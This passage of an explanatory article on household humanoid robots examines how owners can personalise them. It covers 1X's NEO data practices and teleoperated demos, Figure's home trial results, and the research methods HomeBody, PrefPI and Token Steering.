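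Accounts of data sharing differ. The Jerusalem Post reported that 1X would ask early buyers to agree to let operators see inside their homes, because the company needs the data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a company FAQ saying that owners can opt out and that 1X won't use the data to build a profile of them. That promise protects privacy, but it also implies that sharing data improves NEO for people in general and does little to fit it to the household that supplied the data.

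Opting out doesn't keep all data at home, either. SMARTmania reports that NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task, though the servers aren't supposed to store it. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers the company's website and doesn't mention the robot's cameras or operators. A newer policy may cover both.

Owners who consent also can't control what people later do with the images. In 2020, test versions of a Roomba vacuum photographed the homes of people who had agreed to data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the images, and some of the images, including one of a woman on the toilet, ended up in closed social media groups.

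### What reporters saw

According to the product page, NEO works autonomously by default. In the best-known outside test, the Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that a person in a VR headset controlled the robot for every task.

SMARTmania describes an early press test, apparently the same one, in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It also nearly fell over while closing the dishwasher. A human was controlling the robot, so these problems came from its body and the remote control, and a better planner wouldn't have fixed them.

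The test took place at 1X's headquarters, so it couldn't show how well the no-go zones and permissions work in somebody's home. It is also more than a year old, and 1X has since published videos of NEO ironing a shirt and watering plants with newer software, though the company chose which videos to publish. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, said that NEO would do most tasks by itself later in 2026, but acknowledged that the quality wouldn't be great at first.

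### Why competence limits personalisation

Figure, a rival American company, has published a success rate for work in real homes. Market Business News reports that Figure's humanoids, running its Helix 2.5 software, completed 56 percent of trials in 30 homes where they had received no training. They tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, but with the same task-specific data and other conditions, completed 9 percent.

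That is a large improvement, and the standard was strict. But the test was Figure's own, and the company cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. The trials measured whether the robot made the bed but not whether it did so the way the residents like.

If the two are independent, the probability that an owner gets what they want is

probability that the robot finishes the task × probability that the plan suits the owner

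TidyBot's summaries raised the share of suitable placements from 45.6 to 91.2 percent. For a robot that finishes 56 percent of its tasks, the same gain would raise the share of tasks both finished and done suitably from about 26 to 51 percent. For one that finishes 9 percent, that share would rise from about 4 to 8 percent. The figures come from very different tests, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why personalisation adds little when a robot rarely finishes its tasks.

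The loss L_u does not capture this problem because it compares the default only with feasible plans. Suppose an owner wants towels folded in thirds and the robot can only fold them in half. No feasible plan is better than the default, so L_u is zero even though the towels are not folded the way the owner wants. As robots learn more ways to do each chore, L_u can grow even if their defaults stay the same. Personalisation should therefore matter more for capable robots than for the ones now on sale.

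Failures also make feedback harder to interpret. If an owner moves a towel from the floor to a shelf, the robot may have misjudged where towels go or dropped it by accident.

### HomeBody: a general model with named skills

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, uses OpenAI's GPT Astra to direct a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid. GPT Astra is a general-purpose model that the team did not train for the robot. It can call skills for navigating, picking up an object, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. This is the same basic arrangement as in SayCan, with a far stronger model.

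The robot first explores the room, with GPT Astra choosing where to go. It records video, depth images and laser scans, which the model uses to build a virtual copy of the room. When someone gives an instruction, the model chooses a skill and a target, then uses the result of the attempt to decide what to do next.

In one demonstration, a person asked for their forgotten medicine, which was out of view. The robot used stored images to find the right drawer, opened it and handed the medicine over. In another, it gathered coffee bags in the middle of a kitchen island and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and orange juice. Two demonstrations are too few to show how often the robot would succeed. The memory that Huh and colleagues describe also covers where things are, but not how a particular person wants them.

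Still, this design allows every kind of control described in the earlier sections. Each step has a name, so software could list the steps for the owner, or pause the robot before it throws a carton away. A preference written in the prompt could also carry over if another model replaced GPT Astra, which the design allows.

### When there is no list of steps

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. NEO's model, Redwood, works roughly this way. According to Segal's *1X* (2025), a report for investors, a separate language model interprets what the owner says and passes structured input to Redwood, which controls the legs and arms together. A preference about jars would make a difference only if that input included it.

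An owner can read a written plan and change "put the mug in the cupboard" to "put the mug on the shelf". A vision-language-action model produces only movements, so the owner has no plan to read or edit, and software such as Safety Chip has no named skill to check before the robot acts. In some robots, a language model chooses the steps and a vision-language-action model carries them out. The owner could then still edit the order of the chores, but not the path of a full glass across the room.

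The owner can still reword the instruction, but the model may not follow it. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) put blue and green blocks of two shapes around a bowl and told a robot which one to pick up. For two of the commands, including the one for the green cube, the model chose the wrong block every time.

1X's newer software may offer another way to preview what the robot will do. According to SMARTmania, NEO first generates a short video of how the task should look and then converts it into movements. In principle, the owner could watch the video and reject it. But the system needs 12 seconds of computing for 5 seconds of movement, and few people would want to approve a chore five seconds at a time.

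### PrefPI: choosing the better attempts

People often know which movement they prefer when they see it, even if they can't describe it. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, use such choices to retrain a vision-language-action model. The robot attempts a task a few dozen times, and the user picks the attempts they like best. The model then learns two versions of the task, one from the chosen attempts and one from all the successful attempts so far. The software compares the versions and exaggerates the difference:

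new probability of a movement ∝ p × (p₊ / p)^w

Here p is the movement's probability among the successful attempts, p₊ is its probability among the chosen ones, and w is the strength of the steering. Suppose the robot can carry a bowl along a high path or a low one, and it takes the high path in 10 percent of the successful attempts and 25 percent of the chosen ones. With w = 1, it would take the high path 25 percent of the time, as in the chosen attempts. This rises to 75 percent with w = 3 and 96 percent with w = 5, the value in the main simulations. The formula is an idealisation, because the real software applies the steering while the model is generating each movement.

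The robot then makes new attempts, and the user chooses again. Repetition matters because the first round may not include the movement the user wants. PrefPI can work towards an unfamiliar movement by building on the best attempts from each round, whereas LLM-Personalize's self-training couldn't learn from a placement the planner never tried.

A real robot arm first needed 100 demonstrations of putting a cube on a plate, because the original model never succeeded at the task. Three rounds of 50 attempts each then raised the cube's highest point from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. In a separate experiment, five rounds of 30 attempts each cut the average time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The success rate stayed above 90 percent in most rounds.

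Stronger steering was less reliable in simulation. The early rounds produced about half the total change, mostly with success rates above 90 percent, but steering further reduced task success by 20 to 30 percent. In one test with a different kind of model, success fell to roughly 30 percent. In that test, another method, FDPP, achieved a bigger change and a higher success rate, though it used about twice as many attempts.

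Rho and colleagues prove that stronger steering can't make the average result worse by the user's ranking. The proof assumes idealised versions of the model, but a real robot is more likely to drop things when it moves in unfamiliar ways, so an owner who asks for a much higher path may also get more spills.

The variety in the original training also affected how well steering worked. Rho and colleagues trained two models on sets of demonstrations with the same average carrying height, but one set covered a wider range of heights. After steering, the model with the more varied training reached about 24 centimetres with over 85 percent success, while the other reached about 20 centimetres with roughly 50 percent. A company whose operators all demonstrate a chore the same way may make its robots harder to personalise later.

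A formula ranked the simulated attempts by measurable qualities such as height, so these tests don't show how consistently people would choose. Watching 150 attempts of 11 to 20 seconds would take an owner 27 to 50 minutes, and someone would have to put the cube back each time. The result is also a set of weights that the owner can't read. An owner might accept this for a movement the robot makes every day, but hardly for every chore.

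### Token Steering: nudging a movement under way

Chan and Kao's method, Token Steering, lets the user change a robot's movement while it is happening, without retraining the model. It works with models that produce each short stretch of movement as a series of tokens, much as a language model produces text. In the model they used, π₀-FAST, the first tokens set the broad direction of the movement and the later ones add fine detail.

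When the user presses a key for left, right, forward, back, up or down, the software converts that direction into tokens and substitutes them for the first few the model would have generated. The model then generates the rest using the camera images and the instruction, so it still handles details such as how to grip a block.

Chan and Kao tested how many tokens to replace by telling the robot to pick up "the block" when there were four. The robot took the block in the indicated direction 38 percent of the time with one token replaced, and every time with two. Replacing six made its path less direct and sometimes caused it to overshoot, because the model had less influence over the movement.

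Nudges also corrected the robot when it misinterpreted which block to take. In the two cases where it had always chosen the wrong block, nudges led it to the right one every time, with the user steering less than a quarter of the movement.

Seven people then used the method on two household tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. It succeeded 10.0 percent of the time alone and 72.5 percent with nudges, and the median time for successful attempts fell from 74 to 42 seconds. In the second, it had to swap two sponges using a spare plate. The model has no memory of what it has already done, and the robot never completed the swap alone. With partial credit for each sponge moved correctly, it scored 16.7 percent alone and 93.8 percent with nudges.

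Most of this gain came from rescuing a failing robot, and the researchers, not the participants, chose the tasks. Chan and Kao also didn't compare nudging with full remote control. They expect that a person steering the arm entirely with the same six keys would shut the drawer hard, whereas the model slowed down and closed it gently. If so, the method could suit people who can give only simple signals, including through a brain implant.

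Token Steering requires the user to watch the robot, so it doesn't suit chores scheduled for when nobody is home. Unlike DROC, it also doesn't save corrections, so the robot would reach for the wrong block again the next day and need the same nudge.
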